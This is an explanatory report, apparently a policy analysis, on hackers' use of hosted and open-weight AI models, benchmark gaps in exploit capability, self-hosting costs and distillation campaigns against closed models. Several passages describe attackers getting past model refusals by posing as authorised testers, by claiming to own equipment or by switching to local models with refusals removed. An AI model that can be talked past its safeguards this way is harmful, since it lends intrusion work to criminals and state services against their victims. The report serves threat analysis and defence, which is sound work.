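The group could have run the model on its own hardware, since a model with 32 billion parameters can run on a single powerful graphics card, which a military intelligence service can afford. Instead, it relied on Hugging Face to host the model and accepted that the company could cut off the malware's access. The group may have been experimenting, or it may have considered the convenience worth the risk.

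CERT-UA could identify the model because the malware had to contain the model's name and a way to reach it. If the malware had instead sent its requests through the group's own server to a self-hosted model, an analyst might have found only the server's address. Malware samples will therefore reveal hosted models more often than self-hosted ones. The providers' own reports have the same bias, so agreement between the two kinds of evidence does not prove that self-hosting is rare.

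### Open-source frameworks and unidentified models

Journalists and security firms often call an attack "open source" when only its agent framework is. Frameworks such as Hermes Agent are free to download and modify, but users can connect them to Claude as easily as to DeepSeek.

Dream, the Israeli firm that investigated the July 2026 attack on Taiwanese government systems, found an online archive of 1,395 files and traced the attack to two open-source frameworks, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reported that the attackers had used eight open-source AI models. But that number seems to come from the eight agents that worked in parallel, and a single model can power all of them. Dream did not identify the model.

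The attackers had to present the operation as an authorised test to get past the model's safeguards. Someone running an open-weight model with its refusals removed would not need a cover story, so the attackers were probably using a closed model or an open-weight one with its safeguards intact.

Their link to the Chinese state is also uncertain. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* rates a contractor close to the state or a patriotic volunteer as the most likely culprit, with direct state sponsorship nearly as likely. Only Dream has published an analysis of the files. Tenable found no connection to the Zhuhai hacker, although he used the same framework.

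Another exposed server turned up in October 2026. According to *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, by the security company VULONE, one operator ran 66 AI-driven operations and gained some level of access in 48. His targets included Vietnam's defence ministry, Taiwan's legislature and Indonesia's intelligence agency. VULONE concluded that he was after money and found no evidence of state sponsorship, although the targets look like those of a spy.

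He paid for his AI through six subscription accounts and 16 identities on the coding service CodeBuddy, where he checked in every day to save money. His platform used an estimated 36.7 billion tokens in twelve days, or about 35,000 a second. Much of that was probably text that his agents read repeatedly, which takes less computing to process than new text, but he would still have needed a substantial number of AI chips to handle the same traffic himself. An operator who runs dozens of agents at once therefore has a practical reason to stay with hosted services, although using them leaves records. VULONE considers the billing and identity records behind this operator's AI accounts the best way to learn his name.

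Google reported in the autumn that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). As the headline suggests, the scale of an operation has become a poor guide to who is behind it. Ten years ago, simultaneous attacks on ministries in several countries would have pointed to an intelligence service, but the October case involved a single operator.

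In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group described what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran without a person directing any stage. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' system, which Google calls exploit_agent, combined frontier models with locally hosted ones. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Google inferred from comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian, but it did not name a group or state.

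The attackers could have sent the hardest steps to a frontier model and used their local models for steps that it refused or that were too simple to be worth paying for. Banning the frontier account would then have removed only part of their system.

Otto also reports that Google saw the open-source frameworks CAIRN and PentAGI used against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia. A group linked to China was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage. These findings show that state-linked hackers are adopting agents, but one cannot tell from a framework's name whether the model it uses has open weights.

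### When a refusal leads to a local model

The clearest recovered case of an operator moving to self-hosting involves model refusals, not an account ban. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes a lone operator in Taiwan, of unknown allegiance, who built a network of 12 AI agents and targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped him set up the network but repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses or attack anything. Chinese commercial models with open weights also refused, and some of their replies included lectures on the law.

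He turned to models on his own hardware that someone had "abliterated", meaning their weights had been altered to remove refusals. They did what he asked, but less well. His hardware limited them, they made frequent mistakes, and they produced more material than he could sort through. He had told the agents not to bother him, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their task. He still broke into universities and emergency services and stole medical data.

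Acronis, a cybersecurity company, thinks the attacker probably wanted money, though his affiliation is unclear. A state service could have bought better hardware and run a stronger model, so his difficulties probably overstate what a state would lose by switching to an open-weight model. He may also have had an easier option, which was to forge a letter when the commercial models requested proof that he had permission. Acronis does not know whether that would have worked, but Slime22 and the attackers in Taiwan got their models to cooperate by posing as testers.

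Many other attackers needed only a simple lie to get models to comply. Talos, Cisco's security research team, collected logs of prompts that attackers had left on computers and servers. Most of these attackers succeeded, often just by claiming to own the equipment or to be taking part in an authorised search for bugs. *Open weight model advances make the Mythos debate moot*, from the security news outlet Risky Biz, describes a similar case in which an attacker with little skill succeeded with two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, by framing vague requests the right way.

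Talos did find one criminal who switched models. A Spanish speaker seeking cryptocurrency argued at length with a model that refused to help him find flaws in an app on Telegram. He then moved to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly, and in at least one case his agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users. Talos does not report where that model ran. The new model suited his task better than the one he had left, which was not true for the operator in Taiwan.

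The logs that Talos studied come mostly from people who use cloud-based models, because tools such as Claude Code and Codex leave these logs behind. People who had already moved to their own models would be less likely to appear in them. The logs suggest that attackers can often stay with a mainstream model, but they are weaker evidence that few attackers leave.

### The cases compared

In the table, "closed service" means the developer ran the model and could end access. "Not known" in the last column means it is not established whether any ban or refusal came before or after the attackers used the listed model.

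| Actor | Link to a state | Model | Hosted or self-hosted | Did a ban or refusal come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai hacker | None found | DeepSeek | Hosted by DeepSeek | Not known; OpenAI refused requests and disabled an account |
| Grimfengxi and Teleboyi | Affiliated with the Chinese government, according to TeamT5 | DeepSeek | Not known | Not known |
| Huapi | Affiliated with the Chinese government, according to TeamT5 | Probably DeepSeek | Not known | Not known |
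| Slime22 | Not specified | Claude | Closed service | Not known |
| Chinese seller of hacking tools | One customer overlaps with Mustang Panda | ChatGPT | Closed service | Not known |
| APT28, with LAMEHUG | Russian military intelligence; moderate confidence that the malware is APT28's | Qwen2.5-Coder | Hosted, through Hugging Face | Yes, a ban about 17 months earlier, with no sign that it was the cause |
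| Attackers of Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Suspected, unproven | Not identified | Not known | Not known |
| Operator of the server found in October 2026 | None found | Models behind subscriptions and CodeBuddy accounts | Hosted | Not known |
| Russian-speaking users of exploit_agent | None named | Frontier and local models | Both | Not known |
| Operator in Taiwan, with BOSSAI | Unclear | Models with refusals removed | Self-hosted | Yes, refusals |
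| Spanish-speaking criminal | None found | An uncensored model | Not known | Yes, a refusal |

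## Tests of how much capability a switch costs

The operator in Taiwan got worse work out of his local models, but a state service could run far stronger ones. How much the service would still lose by leaving a closed model depends on the task and on how much that model had restricted its help.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), regularly measure the capability gap between closed and open-weight models, as does the research group Epoch AI. They express the gap in months, in points on a scale, or both.

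### What months and points measure

An evaluator measures the gap in months by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as the open-weight one and counting the time between the two releases. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, did this in June 2026 with a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, then Z.ai's newest model, scored 51. The closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The gap in months therefore shows how long ago closed models first reached the ability an operator falls back on, and it can be short even when the best closed models have just jumped far ahead.

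Points capture such jumps better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from many test results. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's charts, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, and the same gap can lower the success rate much more on hard tasks than on easy ones. If the stronger model solves half of the tasks at some level of difficulty (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points behind solves 9 percent (odds of 1 to 10). On easy tasks, where the stronger model solves 99 percent, the weaker one still solves 91 percent.

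### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the most recent estimate for hacking, reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was about as capable as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer lag behind the US frontier for DeepSeek V4, which CAISI tested in the spring.

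| Date | Evaluator | Open-weight models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During 2025 | AISI | Releases from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average of the leading models | General | 3 |
| April 2026 | CAISI, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average of the leading models since January | General | 4 |
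| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

Only AISI's figures clearly show the gap between open-weight and closed models narrowing, and distillation from closed models may have contributed. Epoch's estimate of the gap in general capability was slightly longer in 2026 than in 2025. Its October figure for hacking does not prove that the gap has widened since July, because each evaluator uses its own tests. Counting back by that figure from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February 2026, about where CAISI had already placed the older GLM-5.2.

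Epoch AI compares the four-month general gap, which is 8 points on its index, to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. It warns that the true gap may be larger, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to the benchmarks it collects. CAISI saw a similar pattern with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's own private coding test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. AISI sees a smaller bias toward overstating the gap, because it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

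An operator who needs only the capability they had when banned must wait some months to regain it. Someone who lost Opus 4.6 in February 2026 could have gotten roughly the same hacking capability from GLM-5.2 in June. During that gap, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws, which is why AISI treats it as preparation time.

### Exploits and code

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The model earns partial credit for steps such as causing a crash or reading memory the exploit should not have access to.

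On each agentic test, CAISI ran all the models in the table with the same basic agent software and the same budget. The science questions need no agent. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

| Score in percent | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building browser exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Solving hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
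| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing reported bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the closed models on science questions and was not far behind in fixing bugs, but it scored barely half as high as GPT-5.5 on exploits and on rewriting programs. An operator would therefore hardly notice the switch when repairing a script, but would notice it when attacking a browser.

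Moonshot's larger Kimi K3 narrowed the difference in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never reached the top step, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Because the scores include partial credit, they obscure this difference, which matters a great deal to an attacker because a crash alone does not let him steal anything.

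Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 look better. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym tests whether a model can crash old versions of programs when given a description of a known flaw. Epoch suspects that the best models are now so close to the highest achievable score that their order reveals little. On the harder ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored below both closed models.

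Later in the year, Epoch tested GLM-5.3 on a more practical task. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the fix can appear in public code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This shows that an operator no longer needs a closed model to exploit a serious browser flaw that someone else has already found. Anthropic had earlier found that Mythos Preview could build 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. The two experiments counted different things, so they do not show that GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview.

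### Long operations

AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and a 32-step path from first access to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and Kimi K3 step 17, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which had kept up with Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks, did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model that had been out for seven months.

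Small differences in reliability can explain much of this. If a model succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time and any failure ends the attack, it has a 72 percent chance (0.99³²) of completing all 32 steps. At 97 percent per step, the chance falls to 38 percent. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the formula exaggerates the gap, but the weaker model is still more likely to get stuck. AISI cannot tell whether the stalls came from a lack of hacking skill or from trouble planning over many steps.

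Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* favours the second explanation. Irregular, a security company, ran Kimi K3 on hardware it controlled and found it strong on short technical tasks. Kimi K3 was also the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, about half a year after closed models began solving them in early 2026. It made progress on open-ended research into real targets but produced no verified result. Irregular concludes that open-weight models lack reliability over long operations more than they lack security knowledge.

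Closed models have since improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two newest models solved it in every completed run, while its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI plans to test other companies' models later, so it is not yet known how far an open-weight model would get. "The Last Ones" was an easier target than most real organisations because it had no defenders and models were not penalised for setting off alarms.

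### Finding flaws

Mythos Preview's lead is much clearer in building exploits than in finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

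Epoch had no good benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at disclosures instead. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than in an average month of 2025. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and extra spending on the search could explain much of the rise. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE says that even some small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview.

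Searches for flaws also suit cheap models because an operator can run many at once. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that tasks both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one attempt with Opus costs as much as about 44 with DeepSeek. If the cheaper model had a one in ten chance per attempt on a harder task, and each attempt were independent, it would succeed at least once in 44 attempts with probability 1 − 0.9⁴⁴, or 99 percent. This works only if the operator can recognise the success without much work. Epoch found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves experts' time. Repetition also can't help with a task that the weaker model never solves, such as taking full control in ExploitBench.

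An independent evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, cited by Risky Biz, fits this pattern less well. Kimi K2.5 came out in late January 2026, about two months after Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. It was competitive with both on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so the closed models had some advantage in discovery too. Risky Biz does not report whether the three models had the same agent software and budget.

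The agent software can matter more than the model. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test in which the security company Semgrep had AI tools look for a common web flaw that lets one user open another's records. Semgrep scored them by F1, a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent, and Claude Code scored 37 or 28 percent depending on its configuration. Semgrep's own system, which used a workflow built for the purpose, scored 53 to 61 percent.

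The result suggests that a state team could gain more from good software around an open-weight model than it would lose by leaving a closed one. It does not show that GLM-5.2 is better than Claude at finding flaws, because the set-ups differed. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) also argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk, although Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the defences it recommends.

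An operator can also use several open-weight models together. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) tested models on ten simulated break-ins with equal token budgets. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker on its own than Z.ai's GLM 5.1, but it approached the problems differently, so the two could do more together than either alone. Comparing a closed model with only the best open-weight model therefore somewhat overstates how much capability an operator loses by switching.

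On ordinary websites, the newest open-weight models match closed ones or come close. BB Arena (2026) sets agents against 100 simulated web services without showing them the source code. As of late November, Claude Opus 5 had solved 22 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 21, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol had each solved 12. The agents faced the same targets, but Claude ran at the "High" setting and DeepSeek at "Max", so their budgets may have differed.

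Tsarimi (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model*, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash broke into all 11 vulnerable targets in a test by the security company Enclave, at a total cost of $4.65. In five cases it got in by a route the designers had not planned. This makes the score a poorer measure of the skills they meant to test, but an unplanned route would be just as useful to an attacker.

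K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reports a third result, from the evaluation company Vals. A DeepSeek model came only slightly behind Daybreak, an OpenAI hacking model with restricted access, at breaking into computer networks. The gap is much smaller than the one the government institutes measured in July. DeepSeek's models may have improved since then, or the Vals tasks may be easier than a browser exploit or a 32-step attack.

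### When a closed model refuses

Most of the government scores for closed models overstate the capability a banned operator had. CAISI and AISI switched off the separate filters that companies run around their strongest models, to measure the models' full ability. Those filters stay on for paying customers, so an operator who lost a public version of Opus 4.8 may never have been able to use it without them, as CAISI did.

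If refused tasks count as zero, a model's usable score is its benchmark score multiplied by the share of tasks it accepts. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 percent. If GLM-5.2 accepts every task, it has the higher usable score once Opus refuses more than 44 percent of them (1 − 21.4 ÷ 38.1). For Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2 percent, the threshold is 63 percent. Refusals are unlikely to be random, however, because filters probably block the most dangerous requests most often, and those may be the ones an attacker values most.

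How often GLM-5.2 refuses depends on how the request is worded. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but none of its ten exploit-building tasks that had no stated bad purpose. The nonprofit SaferAI also recorded no refusals on offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint British and American tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but the refusals hardly hindered AISI's testing.

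Closed models do not always refuse much more often than open-weight ones. In the case Risky Biz describes, a low-skilled hacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to attack companies over more than 1,000 sessions. GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, a rate of at most 1 percent, so he could use nearly all of the models' raw ability. Both models date from late 2025, though, and companies have since put stricter filters on their most capable models.

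Researchers from Google and Accenture said at a conference in August 2026 that criminal and state-aligned groups were turning to open-weight models to get around guardrails, Cybersecurity Dive reports. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, added that attackers prefer not to work where a company might observe them. Groups that switch for these reasons are not doing so because of account bans.

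### What self-hosting costs

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 500 gigabytes (GB). A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB after the weights are loaded. Most of that holds data about the text the model has already processed. Long sessions and additional agents need more of this memory, so a single server is barely enough for serious use.

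DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, according to a VentureBeat article on its launch (Franzen, 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a smaller GLM-5.3 model with 320 billion. Irregular puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion, of which only 104 billion are active for any one token. Activating only some of the parameters reduces computation but not memory, because each token may use different ones.

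| Model | Weights at 4 bits | 80 GB chips for the weights alone | Eight-chip servers | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller GLM-5.3, 320 billion parameters | 160 GB | 2 | 1 | 480 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 552 billion | 276 GB | 4 | 1 | 364 GB |
| Any model with 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | 1 | 140 GB |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | 3 | 520 GB |

Storing parameters at 4 bits also rounds them coarsely, which can make a model worse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits and found no significant loss. But at 8 bits, every figure for the weights in the table doubles, and a trillion parameters no longer fit on one server.

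This rough estimate assumes, in round numbers, that a server costs $300,000, lasts four years and draws 10 kilowatts, and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each server then costs $75,000 a year, plus about $9,000 for power. The three servers for Kimi K3 would cost $900,000 to buy, which works out to roughly $250,000 a year including power but not salaries. If a national intelligence service gave ten teams a set each, it would spend $9 million on hardware. A large service can afford that, although one in Russia, Iran or North Korea might struggle to obtain the chips.

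A small contractor would find a server harder to afford. The Chinese start-up that sells hacking software for $44,500 to $74,000 would need four to seven sales to pay for one. TeamT5's view that Kimi K3 costs too much for hackers is plausible for a firm of that size. Such a firm could instead rent eight chips for two weeks for about $5,400, assuming $2 per chip per hour, but the cloud company could end the rental.

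Hosted models are cheaper still. Take the operator found in October 2026 whose agents used 36.7 billion tokens in twelve days, and suppose he had sent all of it to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's off-peak price per million tokens is $0.003 for text the model has recently read, $0.15 for new text and $0.60 for output. If 97 percent of his tokens were repeated text, 2 percent new text and 1 percent output, each 100 million tokens would cost

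97 × $0.003 + 2 × $0.15 + 1 × $0.60 = $1.19

The contractor's twelve days of traffic would cost about $440 on a hosted model, or $13,000 over a year at the same pace. His own server would cost more than six times as much, assuming it could handle the traffic. A contractor who cares more about money than secrecy will therefore choose a hosted model, even though someone else can switch it off.

An operator that already has the hardware can sometimes switch to a better model at no extra cost. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains come from further training. A team already running GLM-5.2 could replace the weights and keep its servers. Operators who can afford only a consumer graphics card are further behind. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for such cards lagged the best closed models by a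 year or less.

### Where the gap matters

Phishing emails and propaganda posts need fluent text, which open-weight models have produced well for some time. None of these tests measures phishing directly, but a model that almost matches closed ones on graduate-level science should be able to write a convincing email. The tests do suggest that operators who switch would lose real capability in long attacks and difficult exploits.

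| Task | Likely loss from switching | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing text, translation and posts | Very small | Near-equal scores on general knowledge |
| Routine scripts | Small | GLM-5.2 fixed 75 percent of reported bugs, closed models 81 to 90 percent |
| Reconnaissance | Small | State-affiliated groups already use DeepSeek for it |
| Breaking into ordinary websites | Small with the newest models | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 of 100 targets, Claude Opus 5 solved 22 |
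| Exploiting a flaw after its fix is public | Moderate | GLM-5.3 built Firefox exploits, but closed models still lead on ExploitBench |
| Finding unknown flaws in well-defended software | Probably substantial | Kimi K2.5 trailed closed models, and Kimi K3 had no verified result on real targets |
| Taking full control through a browser flaw | Large | Kimi K3 managed it on none of 41 flaws, the best closed models on 20 |
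| Long attacks without human help | Large | Kimi K3 completed 1 of 10 attempts, the two best closed models 6 and 7 |

The estimate for finding unknown flaws is the least certain, because there are almost no good tests of discovery and a patient operator can make up for a weaker model with many cheap attempts. The estimates for browser exploits and long attacks are based on better tests, but they use models from July and compare Kimi K3 with closed models whose filters were off.

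A state can use skilled staff to make up for part of the lost capability. When an open-weight agent stalls at step 17, an experienced hacker can solve the problem and let the agent continue. The attack can then go on, but it requires more staff time, and the number of attacks the service can run at once again depends on how many skilled people it employs. A contractor with ten employees would reach that limit much sooner than a military intelligence unit.

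## How access to closed models improves open-weight ones

Some of an open-weight model's skill may come from the closed model that a banned hacker has just lost access to. American AI companies and US government agencies accuse Chinese developers of training their models on answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini, often collected through fraudulent accounts. The companies ban those accounts too. If these bans work, the best open-weight models improve more slowly, which sets back every hacker who uses them, including those who never had an account with a closed model.

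Hackers lose their accounts for attacking people, while developers of open-weight models lose theirs for training a competing model, or for using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it, even if each request is harmless. A ban on a hacker affects him the same day, but a ban on a developer does not affect hackers until the developer's next model comes out, because a ban cannot weaken weights that people have already downloaded.

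### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer sends prompts, such as programming tasks or maths problems, to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves its answers. The developer then discards the wrong or badly written answers and trains a weaker model (the student) on the rest. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers have used sets of around a million prompts, and that getting good ones is often the hardest part.

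During training, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher actually wrote, and the sum runs over the whole answer. A token the student thought 50 percent likely adds 0.7 to the loss, and one it thought 1 percent likely adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where it would have written something different.

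An open-weight model can learn much more from a closed model's reasoning than from its final answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on maths problems. The model solved 3 percent of simple word problems after training on only questions and final answers, and 52 to 55 percent after training with worked solutions from Claude, GPT or Gemini. The gain was smaller on a harder set of problems, where worked solutions raised its score from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent.

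The student's size also matters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares versions of Qwen2.5 that learned from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1 percent, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8 percent.

Developers of closed models usually hide the raw reasoning or show only a summary, so anyone who wants to distil the models has to find another way to obtain it. Anthropic reports that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Hiding the reasoning only partly protects against distillation. *The Distillation Game* found that a student model still learned something from summaries.

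After imitation, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The attempts have to be the student's own, but imitating a teacher beforehand can make the first successes more common. For example, if the student gets 64 attempts at a task and succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, it has a 6 percent chance of at least one success to learn from (1 − 0.999⁶⁴). If imitation has raised its success rate to 5 percent, that chance is 96 percent.

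### The campaigns against Claude and Gemini

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It traced some of the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

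By September, Anthropic had linked seven Chinese developers to such campaigns.

| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
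| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | |

The first round of bans did not end the practice. In July, DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than five times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Some of the increase may come from Anthropic catching more, because it improved its detection during the year.

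Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic has measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic says the answers went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges, through more than 25,000 accounts, to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. That figure overlaps with the September count. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training environments and research new model designs, so without access it would lose engineering help as well as training data.

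Like DeepSeek, Moonshot secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One customer, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance footage of a man in Chengdu and asked whether he was behaving abnormally. State-backed users of a hosted Chinese model can therefore help train its successor without knowing it.

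According to Google's February 2026 report on distillation, the company's Threat Intelligence Group found frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to copy Gemini's abilities, but none by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. In one campaign, someone sent more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

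Some researchers with military ties distil closed models themselves. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a Chinese army unit that trained small models on the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The small models summarised code almost as well as GPT-3.5. In such cases the state-backed user is also the developer of the distilled model, so one ban affects both roles. But the papers Cheung reviewed mostly describe experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, and summarising code is far easier than breaking into a network.

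### The US advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work and say it significantly shortens development, but they do not say by how many months.

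The agencies infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These show how much the developers wanted the data, not how much they gained from it. The advisory's list of teacher models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 also includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. Later updates of V3 might explain this discrepancy, but the advisory does not mention them.

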